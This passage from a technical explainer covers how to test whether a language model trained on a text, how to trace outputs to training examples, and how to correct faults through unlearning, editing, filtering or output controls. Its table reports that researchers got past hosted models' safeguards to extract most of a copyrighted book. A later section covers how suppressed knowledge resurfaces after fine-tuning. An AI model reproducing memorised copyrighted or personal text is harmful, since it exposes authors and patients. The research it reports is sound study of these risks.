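A model could not plausibly reproduce several pages of a novel from a short prompt by coincidence. Zhang and colleagues accept such output as sound evidence that the text was used in training, as long as the passage is long and hard to guess and the prompt does not give it away.

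*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The amount memorised varied widely, but Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books. Tests that require an exact match miss some memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that had no measurable chance of appearing word for word but an 86% chance of appearing with at most five small edits.

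Hosted models also repeat books, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered these shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only long, nearly exact passages:

| Hosted model | Share of the book recovered | Had to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
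| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These are the best results for a very famous book, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10%. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones have since succeeded them.

Extracting a text from a model shows that the words were in the training data, but not which copy the developer used. Some models that could reproduce little of a book still reproduced its best-known passages, probably because other websites quote them. A model that reproduces nearly a whole novel must have trained on most of its text, though possibly from a pirated copy or from many separate excerpts. Failure to extract a text does not show that it was absent from the training data, since models memorise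 only a small part of what they train on and are unlikely to memorise, for example, a leaflet that appears on only one website.

Evidence that a model can reproduce a text can matter in court. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in two American rulings on AI training said the plaintiffs had not convincingly shown that the models could reproduce their works.

### Which models allow which tests

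Most membership tests need the probability of every token in a text the tester supplies. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate these probabilities. A hosted service that reports probabilities only for the tokens its model generates does not give enough information. Ahmed and colleagues had no log-probabilities from any of the four hosted models they tested, and Huang and colleagues note that Claude does not provide next-token predictions.

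| Method | What the tester needs | Possible on a hosted model that returns only text? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or Min-K% | Token probabilities and comparable unused texts | No |
| Niu and colleagues' framework | The same, some texts of known status and, for a fine-tuned model, access to its base | No |
| *LLM Dataset Inference* | Token probabilities and a held-back set | Only if an arbiter gets more access |
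| Random code | Token probabilities and a code planted in advance | No |
| Word-pair marker | Thousands of replies and a dataset marked in advance | Yes |
| Extraction | Replies and a copy of the text | Yes, but safeguards may block it |

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a model was trained on a collection of documents using only the model's replies, but the method can fail if the developer used fewer than half of the documents. For now, the hospital cannot reliably tell whether a hosted model was trained on MIMIC-IV unless the model's output reproduces some of the notes.

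### What the owner of a local model can look up

Suppose a patient asks whether her discharge record helped train a model. If the hospital trained the model itself and kept both the training file and the table linking rows to patients, a clerk can search for her record in seconds. The clerk can also tell her which version the hospital used and how many times it appears. For a fully open model, she could search the published data herself.

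With a hosted model, she would be testing one document that probably appeared in the training data once, if at all, and she would have no token probabilities or marker to help. She would have strong evidence only if the model recited her record, and then other users might be able to read it too. A publisher with thousands of articles has a better chance, particularly if it planted markers or a court orders the developer to give an arbiter access. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace open records of where training data came from.

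Searching the training file and testing from outside differ most when the patient's record was not used. If the clerk searches the complete file and doesn't find her, the hospital can tell her that it did not train the model on her record. An outside test that finds nothing can't establish this, because training on her record might have left no detectable trace.

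## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples

Finding a patient's record in the training file shows that the hospital used it, but not whether it changed anyone's prediction. Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output. Unlike a membership test, it normally starts from known training data.

The standard definition of cause here is counterfactual: remove the example, retrain the model and see how the output changes. For a training example *z* and a query *z*′ (the case that someone wants explained), this is

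effect of removing *z* = *L*(*z*′, θ₋*z*) − *L*(*z*′, θ)

where *L* is the loss, θ is the weights after training on everything, and θ₋*z* is the weights after training without *z*. If the effect is positive, the model does worse on the query without the example, so the example supported the original answer.

Suppose the hospital's model gives a patient an 80% chance of readmission, and her doctor asks which past patients' records led to that prediction. The hospital could delete each of its 40,000 records in turn and retrain the model without it. If each training run took a second, this would take about 11 hours. For OPEN-1B, which has up to 332 million training documents and took 29.5 days to train, the same process on the original machines would take about 27 million years.

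### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang, brought a shortcut from statistics to deep learning. Instead of deleting an example, it works out what would happen if the example counted slightly less. Training on *n* examples finds the weights that minimise the average loss. Now let example *z* count for an extra amount ε:

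(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ)

Ordinary training has ε = 0, and setting ε to −1/*n* cancels the example completely. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

*H* (dθ/dε) + ∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0

Here ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for dθ/dε gives −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ), the rate at which the weights move as the example gains importance. Multiplying by −1/*n* estimates the move if the example disappears, and multiplying by the query's gradient turns that move into a change in the query's loss:

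estimated effect of removing *z* = (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*′, θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the example's loss is the example's pull on the weights, which is zero if the model already fits the example perfectly. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the weights. The change is small where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples constrain the weights there, and large where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of the query's loss measures how much this change affects the query, so an example with a strong pull can still score zero if the query doesn't depend on the weights it changes.

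### A model with one weight

Suppose four patients stayed in hospital for 2, 4, 6 and 20 days, and a model predicts the same length of stay, θ, for everyone. With a loss of ½(θ − *x*)² for a patient who stayed *x* days, the best θ is the mean, which is 8. Without the 20-day patient, the mean is 4, so removing that patient changes the prediction by −4.

For the influence estimate, the 20-day patient's gradient is 8 − 20 = −12 and the Hessian is 1. The query factor is also 1, because the estimate is for the prediction itself rather than a loss. The estimate is therefore ¼ × (−12) = −3.

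The two answers differ because the formula extends a straight line along what is really a curve. The exact prediction for any ε is

θ = (8 + 20ε) ÷ (1 + ε)

At ε = 0 the slope is 12, so following it to ε = −¼ gives an estimated change of −3. The true change is larger in size, because as the 20-day patient's weight falls, the total weight of the data also falls, and each further reduction moves the prediction more. In this model the estimate is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change. That is three-quarters for four patients, and with 40,000 patients the error would be one part in 40,000.

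Adding up the estimates for a group can be even less accurate. The estimate for removing the 2-day patient is +1.5, so the estimates for the 2-day and 20-day patients sum to −1.5. Removing both patients actually lowers the mean by 3, to 5, which is twice the estimated change.

### Assumptions that fail in large networks

A logistic regression on the hospital's records resembles this small example, because it normally has one best set of weights and training reaches it. Large networks have many equally good sets of weights, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the Hessian can then be singular or indefinite, which leaves the formula undefined. In a model with one weight, a singular Hessian would mean dividing by zero, and a negative one would reverse the sign of the score, so a helpful example would look harmful.

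The usual repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and adds damping, a small positive amount in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this version to language models. The repaired formula estimates how the model would change if the example's importance changed while a penalty kept the weights and outputs close to their current values. This differs from retraining from scratch, which has no such penalty. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

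*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also notes problems with the counterfactual. Retraining with a different random seed changes the model even if the data stay the same, which can hide the effect of one document. Removing one example at a time can also miss the combined effect of a group. If fifty web pages state the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so all fifty could score near zero even though the model learned the fact from them.

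### Approximations for language models

The Hessian is also too big. It has 900 entries for a logistic regression with thirty weights, but would have about 2.6 billion billion for OPEN-1B. Even one gradient per training example takes too much storage, so researchers use random projections to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are.

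Sindlinger and colleagues compare three approximations:

- **Gradient similarity** ignores curvature and sets the Hessian to 1 in every direction. An example scores highly if its gradient points the same way as the query's. This is the cheapest method, but a feature that many texts share, such as common wording, can dominate the scores.
- **TrackStar** estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary across training examples and queries. It gives less importance to the directions that dominate the queries, so that, for example, a phrase repeated in every query counts for less.
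- **K-FAC** approximates the curvature of each layer with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. It assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are independent and that layers do not interact. EK-FAC is a refinement that takes another pass over the data.

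### What text matching can and cannot find

A developer can also skip the gradients and search the training data for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo models in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep those made up of the least likely combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
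3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search score that gives more weight to rare words.

The tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It is this fast because its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

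OLMoTrace's developers warn that a match shows overlap with the training data but does not show that the matching document caused the output. When OLMo tells a patient to call her doctor if she has a fever, OLMoTrace might find those words in the hospital's pneumonia leaflet. But many other pages probably give the same advice, so OLMo would very likely have written the sentence without the leaflet. OLMoTrace can also miss a document that did influence the output, because a model can express what it learned in different words.

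Small changes in wording can make a tracing tool miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a method that compares sets of code fragments, on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Highlighted text can also mislead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that merging overlapping matches can highlight a passage that never appears in full in the corpus.

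OLMoTrace is still useful for checking facts, since a reader can often open the original web page and judge whether it is reliable. Its search would work for any model, but only if whoever runs the search has all the training data.

### Testing attribution by controlled retraining

Most evaluations of influence functions on pretrained language models had not checked whether high-scoring examples contained what the model needed to learn. To check this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on all the data and another on the data without sentences that had a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since those answers depended on the removed sentences. A good attribution method should rank sentences with that property near the top.

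The experiments covered four grammatical patterns, using models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and facts such as the capital of Poland. Filtering worked well for most of the grammatical patterns. In the largest model, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Facts were harder to isolate. In a model trained on Wikipedia, filtering lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on the facts that its data supported.

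The table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring examples that had the tested property, for the largest grammar model and the two factual models. The keyword search is BM25.

| Property | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
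| "The boy hurt himself" | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, in a general corpus | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

These scores come from ranking examples by how much more they supported a correct sentence than an incorrect one. An auditor investigating a real answer rarely has such a pair. When the ranking used only the correct sentence, it was no longer good enough for reflexive pronouns or words like "anymore", though it changed little for the other properties.

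The pairing also put keyword search at a disadvantage on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels out the word "Paris", so the search matches only "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked examples by the correct sentence alone, keyword search improved substantially. The table is therefore weak evidence that influence functions beat keyword search on facts. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which keyword search was better at finding text that stated a fact.

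Many of the examples without the tested property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn to match a pronoun to "boy". Dai and colleagues, whom Sindlinger and colleagues cite, found that removing the most influential sentences without the target pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

The results for facts are more worrying. Of the top ten examples that K-FAC found in Wikipedia, only 19% on average mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to their gradient scaling, which gave a single name more weight in a very short text. A publisher seeking credit for teaching a model a fact could therefore rank below a fragment that doesn't state it.

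The study used one random seed and small models with GPT-2's architecture, and scored samples of about five million sentences. Its largest training set was about 1/2,700 the size of Apertus's. The researchers suggest that influence functions may pick up more abstract patterns in larger models, but they did not test any.

### Where other evaluations agree and differ

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found stronger support for keyword search. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. With one document per fact, a gradient method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, largely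 because each invented fact had a distinctive name or set of words, which real facts often lack.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss function. For a token to which the model gives probability *p*,

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. If the model predicts a word with 99% confidence, its gradient under the usual loss is only 1% of its gradient under the log-odds loss. The usual loss can therefore hide the very words that the model has learned best. Averaging over a whole document then dilutes what is left. In one setting, gradient similarity found 1% of the right documents. Switching to the log-odds loss raised this to 35%, and also counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%.

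The new loss also improved tracing on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, where Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Removing the documents ranked highest by TRAK reduced accuracy on the facts by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, combining the new loss with the ten-token scoring increased the reduction from 30% to 46%.

The same dilution occurred in an attempt to make a model less toxic. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank the training documents of a 160-million-parameter model by their influence on toxic output. Dropping the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half cut it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising small clusters of tokens during training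 reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly compared estimates of a passage's effect with what happened when it was left out of training. They trained three existing models further on 512 short passages, then replayed this training 50 times, leaving out one passage each time. A correlation of 1 between the estimated and actual effects would mean that a method ranked the passages in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

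| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, compressed | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

These conditions are favourable because the further training lasted only 16 updates and each replay kept everything else the same, so random variation could not obscure a passage's effect. The 0.63 for OLMo 3 applies to those 16 updates, not to the model's original pretraining.

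AdamW-influence did best because it follows the training run step by step. Earlier methods of this kind treat each update as the step size times the gradient, but most developers use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that accounting for AdamW raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 in one GPT-2 experiment. But the estimates got worse with larger step sizes and with more training after the example. When they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.67 at the smallest step size and 0.28 at the largest. Pretraining takes many thousands of steps, so estimates for examples used early on could be much less accurate.

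The training examples that an auditor identifies as responsible for a behaviour can also depend on the method used. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients, on the model's internal states, on text similarity and on keywords ranked the training examples quite differently. Even methods of the same kind often agreed only moderately on the full ranking. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An auditor should therefore name the method before seeing any results.

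### Who can trace an answer to its source

A hospital that trains its own small model can measure a record's effect directly instead of estimating it, by removing the record, retraining and comparing the predictions. If the model is a random forest, the hospital should average over many random seeds, or it could mistake random variation for the effect of the record. It can also remove whole groups of records, which is often more informative. In the pneumonia data, deleting one patient with asthma would hardly have changed the model, so a list of influential individuals would probably not have exposed the mistaken low-risk rating for asthmatic patients. Retraining without any of those patients would have shown where the rating came from, but someone would have had to suspect asthma first.

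Retraining a large model to test each training example is too expensive, even for the model's owner. At about $180,000 per training run, NYU Langone could afford to test a few important groups of Lang1's clinical notes this way, but not each note.

The developer of a foundation model can only estimate the effect of a pretraining document, although it can often rerun the much smaller fine-tuning stage. It can check an estimate by retraining a small model without the suspect documents, as long as the small model shows the same behaviour. Another check, which takes less computation, is to add the top-ranked examples and measure how the output changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a test of this kind and compares it with retraining from scratch. But Matlin and colleagues stress that adding and removing examples are different counterfactuals.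 A model that has already learned a fact may gain little from another document about it, even if the first document was essential.

Outsiders can apply the same methods to a fully open model if they have enough computing power. With an open-weight model, they can calculate the gradient for a puzzling answer, but they don't have the training examples to compare it with.

Users of a hosted model don't have access to its gradients or training data, and they cannot remove a document from the data and retrain the model to see what changes. Some chatbots list web pages beside their answers, which can help users check a claim. But the system retrieved those pages while answering, so they are not evidence of what the model learned from in training.

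## How a fault is corrected once it is found

Once an organisation knows which training examples caused a fault, it still has to deal with the fault, and it can do so in three ways. It can remove the cause by changing the data and retraining. It can alter the trained model directly to remove the effect, using fine-tuning, weight editing or unlearning. Unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data. Or it can leave the weights alone and contain the fault by controlling what enters and leaves the model with instructions, retrieved documents or output filters.

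The Taiwanese developers removed a cause of a fault when they rebuilt their readmission label. A clinician who redraws the asthma graph in the pneumonia model removes an effect but leaves the cause in place, because the records still show asthmatic patients dying less often. A hospital that sends every asthmatic patient with pneumonia to a doctor, whatever the model's score, contains the fault without correcting the model.

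| Correction | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|
| Remove the cause | The training record contains the corrected data, and the new model passes the test that the old one failed |
| Remove the effect | The altered model behaves like one retrained without the data, still does so after further fine-tuning, and has lost no other abilities |
| Contain the fault | The whole service, including its filters, passes many varied tests, and nobody can switch the safeguard off unnoticed |

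Outputs alone may not show whether a developer has removed a patient's record or only put a filter in front of the model.

### Removing examples or removing what they taught

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two goals that researchers both call "unlearning". If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital wants the model it would have had without her record, a goal the paper calls untraining. That model might still predict her readmission correctly because it learned from similar patients, and if so, the corrected model should too. If the corrected model instead gets her case badly wrong, the correction has removed too much, and the unusual error could even reveal that her record was once in the training data.

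If fifty web pages taught a language model the wrong dose of a drug and the developer has found only ten of them, even perfectly removing the influence of those ten would probably leave the error in place, because the other forty state the same dose. The developer needs to remove the whole concept and should compare the result with a model retrained without any of the fifty pages. Triantafillou and colleagues reserve the term "unlearning" for this goal, and acknowledge that developers may be unable to list every example of a behaviour.

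Training involves chance, so the comparison is between the range of models that retraining could produce and the range that unlearning could produce. The usual definition requires, for every set *R* of possible models,

Pr[retrained model is in *R*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in *R*] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. If both are 0, the two ranges are identical and the unlearning is exact. Measuring this directly would take many retrained models, which is the expense that developers hope to avoid by unlearning.

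### Retraining only part of a model

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, a method that reduces the computation needed for exact removal. The hospital would split its 40,000 records into ten groups, called shards, and train a separate model on each group of 4,000. The ten models vote on each prediction. If a patient asks the hospital to delete her record, only one model was trained on it, so the hospital retrains that model on the remaining 3,999 records and keeps the other nine.

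SISA also divides each shard into slices. Training adds one slice at a time and saves the weights before each addition. If the patient's record is in the eighth slice, the hospital can restart training from the weights saved before that slice instead of from the beginning. A patient with several stays should have all her records in the same shard, or one request could affect several models.

The savings shrink when requests arrive together. A given shard has a 9 in 10 chance of escaping one random deletion, so the average number of shards that ten random deletions affect is

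10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

The hospital would have to retrain on about 65% of its data. Thirty deletions would affect 9.6 shards on average, so it would have to retrain on nearly all of the data. This fits the finding by Bourtoule and colleagues that sharding saves time only while the number of deletion requests is less than three times the number of shards.

In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests on shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on photos of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photos, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from a pretrained model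 reduced this drop to about two points. But SISA can then remove only the data used after pretraining, so a hospital using a pretrained model could delete its own patients' records exactly but could not delete any of the data used to train the base model.

The hospital's logistic regression doesn't need SISA, since retraining it takes seconds. Lang1 might benefit more. If costs are proportional to the amount of data, one deletion from the one-billion-parameter version would cost about $18,000 with ten shards, instead of $180,000. However, each model would learn from only a tenth of the text, and NYU Langone would have to run ten models for every prediction.

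### Giving each dataset its own module

Random shards suit requests from individuals. If whole datasets might have to go, for example because a licence expires, it makes more sense to give each dataset its own part of the model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, did this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router decides which modules, or experts, process each token. The output is

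*y* = Σ (router's weight for expert *i*) × (output of expert *i*)

over the experts that the router picks. Everyone starts from the same model trained on public text. Each data owner adds one expert and trains it on its own data while the public model stays frozen, so the new expert learns to work alongside it. The owner then shares the expert's weights and keeps the data. To withdraw the data, whoever runs the model removes that expert and its row in the router, without further training.

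The full version of FlexOlmo combined public text with seven other collections, including news, code and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. Training on the collections separately did reduce performance. A smaller version with four collections averaged 47.8, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5 with about twice the training compute.

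The guarantee applies only to whole modules, so removing one news article would require retraining the news expert on 50 billion tokens, still far fewer than the trillion used for the public model. The guarantee also doesn't cover copies of the article in the public text. The version that averaged 52.4 includes a final step that tunes the router with all the experts present, so the settings for the remaining experts depend slightly on the one removed. Strict removal would require skipping that step or repeating it without the removed expert. Shi and colleagues report an average of 51.3 without the tuning step.

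While a module is in use, it can leak some of its training data. Given the openings of 10,000 documents from the maths collection, the model closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on that collection. Shi and colleagues recommend training with formal privacy protection if the data are sensitive, such as patients' notes.

### Unlearning without retraining

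Most existing models have no shards or removable modules, so developers have to alter the finished weights. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign in the training rule:

new weight = old weight + step size × gradient on the text to forget

This makes the text less likely with every step. The loss has no upper limit, so a developer who continues for too long will ruin the model. Developers therefore usually train on other text at the same time, and minimise

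*L*(text to keep) − λ *L*(text to forget)

where λ sets the balance between forgetting and preserving other abilities. None of this rewinds the original training, in which every later update depended on earlier ones.

A perfect result immediately after unlearning may not last. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0% on the material it was supposed to have forgotten, but most of the paper's unlearned models recovered some of the material after further training on harmless data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a model that was trained on information about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. All three methods tested eventually stopped the model from giving those ten names, but harmless fine-tuning could bring them back. The method that suppressed the names soonest was also the most vulnerable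 to this. Rewording the material in varied ways before unlearning it made the forgetting more durable.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes research on image models in which further training on the retained data alone restored forgotten items for most unlearning methods, but did not affect a model retrained without the forgotten data. This suggests that the models that recovered the items had still held the information. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) likewise concludes that a model can stop producing sensitive text without losing the underlying knowledge.

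The effects of newer unlearning methods last longer. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than several standard methods, though less well than retraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested a method that seems to come closer to permanent removal. Even when the researchers trained the model again on part of the forgotten material, it recovered little of the rest. A rival method designed to prevent relearning did much worse, with accuracy on the forgotten material rising to 58%.

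These studies don't establish a single rate at which forgotten material returns. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) notes that researchers often test different methods on different benchmarks with different measures. Many evaluations also omit information a developer needs. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls for evidence that the model has forgotten the target, kept its general abilities and can withstand attempts at extraction. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) adds a check that the model has kept closely related material. For instance, a developer who removed an incorrect drug dose should test whether the model can still state what the drug treats.

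If a hospital downloads a model that the developer says has unlearned some patients' notes, it should repeat the developer's tests after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might undo the correction even though the hospital's training has nothing to do with those patients, and without the tests this might go unnoticed.

### Filtering before pretraining

If removal afterwards is unreliable, developers can try to keep the material out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter searched every document for listed terms and could pass the documents it flagged to a small classifier. The strictest version dropped everything the search flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

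Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, filtering text about one subject out of the training data for all but one model. The filtered models knew much less about that subject and did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of deliberate fine-tuning on the subject, over ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training could withstand.

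In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed a subject during pretraining as well as filtering it out, using medical knowledge as their test case. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. This resistance to retraining would be useful for dangerous knowledge, but it could cause trouble for a hospital that later wanted to teach the model a subject its developer had suppressed.

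Filtering prevents a fault in the next model without correcting the model already in use. It also requires someone to know what to exclude before training starts. A filter would not have helped with the asthma fault, which came from accurate records.

### Editing a single fact

A developer who wants to replace one outdated fact can try to edit the weights that produce it. In a neural network, a layer multiplies an input vector *k* by a matrix of weights *W*. Suppose *k* represents a question about which antibiotic a hospital recommends for pneumonia, and the output *Wk* leads the model to name drug A. The developer wants a different output, *v*, which leads to drug B. The smallest change to the matrix that achieves this is

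*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*. But the edit also shifts the output for any other input *q* by

(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*q*) ÷ (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The last part measures how much *q* overlaps with *k*. If the overlap is 5%, the output for *q* shifts by 5% of the correction. One such shift may be harmless, but the shifts from a thousand edits can add up. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT use more refined formulas that protect common inputs, though they can't remove every overlap. The additive pneumonia model doesn't have this problem, because setting its asthma term to zero changes the predictions only for patients with asthma.

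Damage from successive edits can build up quickly. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edits made one after another under realistic conditions. The model then gave the new answers an average of 9.3% of the time across all methods but one. The exception, which was based on fine-tuning, averaged 40.5%. Edits that describe an event are harder still. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), most methods that alter weights struggled with even one such edit.

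Editing one fact in a model can also worsen its answers to unrelated questions. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), one edit with ROME cut an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 56.7 to 23.4 on questions the edit should not have affected. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested edits to medical facts and found that one popular method had almost no successful edits left after 50 to 100 updates, while AlphaEdit, the most stable method, still did moderately well after 100.

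Editing a model can cause serious damage that the usual tests miss. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and editing method. In three, the model then did no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even though every edited fact came out as intended. A cautious method left one model's exam score unchanged but weakened its ability to judge which retrieved documents to believe about unedited facts. This weakness matters to a hospital that edits a model and also gives it current guidelines to read.

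An edit may also fail to carry over to related facts. A model edited to recommend drug B instead of drug A should also warn about B's side effects, not A's. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 5,000 edits in which methods that alter weights updated fewer than half of the associated facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

### Containing a fault outside the weights

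A hospital can put its current antibiotic guideline in the instructions it sends to the model with every question, and have ordinary software reject any answer that names a different drug. This works with any model, takes an afternoon, and is easy to reverse when the guideline changes. To show that the correction works, the hospital has to test the complete system with questions worded in many ways.

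The old answer is still in the weights, so the correction lasts only as long as the hospital keeps the safeguard in place. This is a bigger problem for open-weight models. A developer that hosts its model can monitor what users send and filter what they receive, as O'Brien and colleagues note, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without those filters.

Retrieved documents can also defeat a correction. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about the excluded subject well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This is a gap in the defence against dangerous knowledge, but it is mostly useful to a hospital, because a model can use a guideline that was never in its training data. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a hosted service could use the same property to give sensitive documents only to trusted users.

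### What European law asks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when it used the data unlawfully. A hospital can easily delete a row from a training file. Whether it also has to do something about a model trained on that row depends partly on whether the model's weights contain personal data.

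At Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, examined whether trained models are anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that they are not always. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about the people in its training set, either by extracting it from the model or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators should consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so they may expect tougher tests of a public model than of one that only employees can reach. A logistic regression with thirty weights would probably meet this standard, but a language model that reproduces discharge notes would not.

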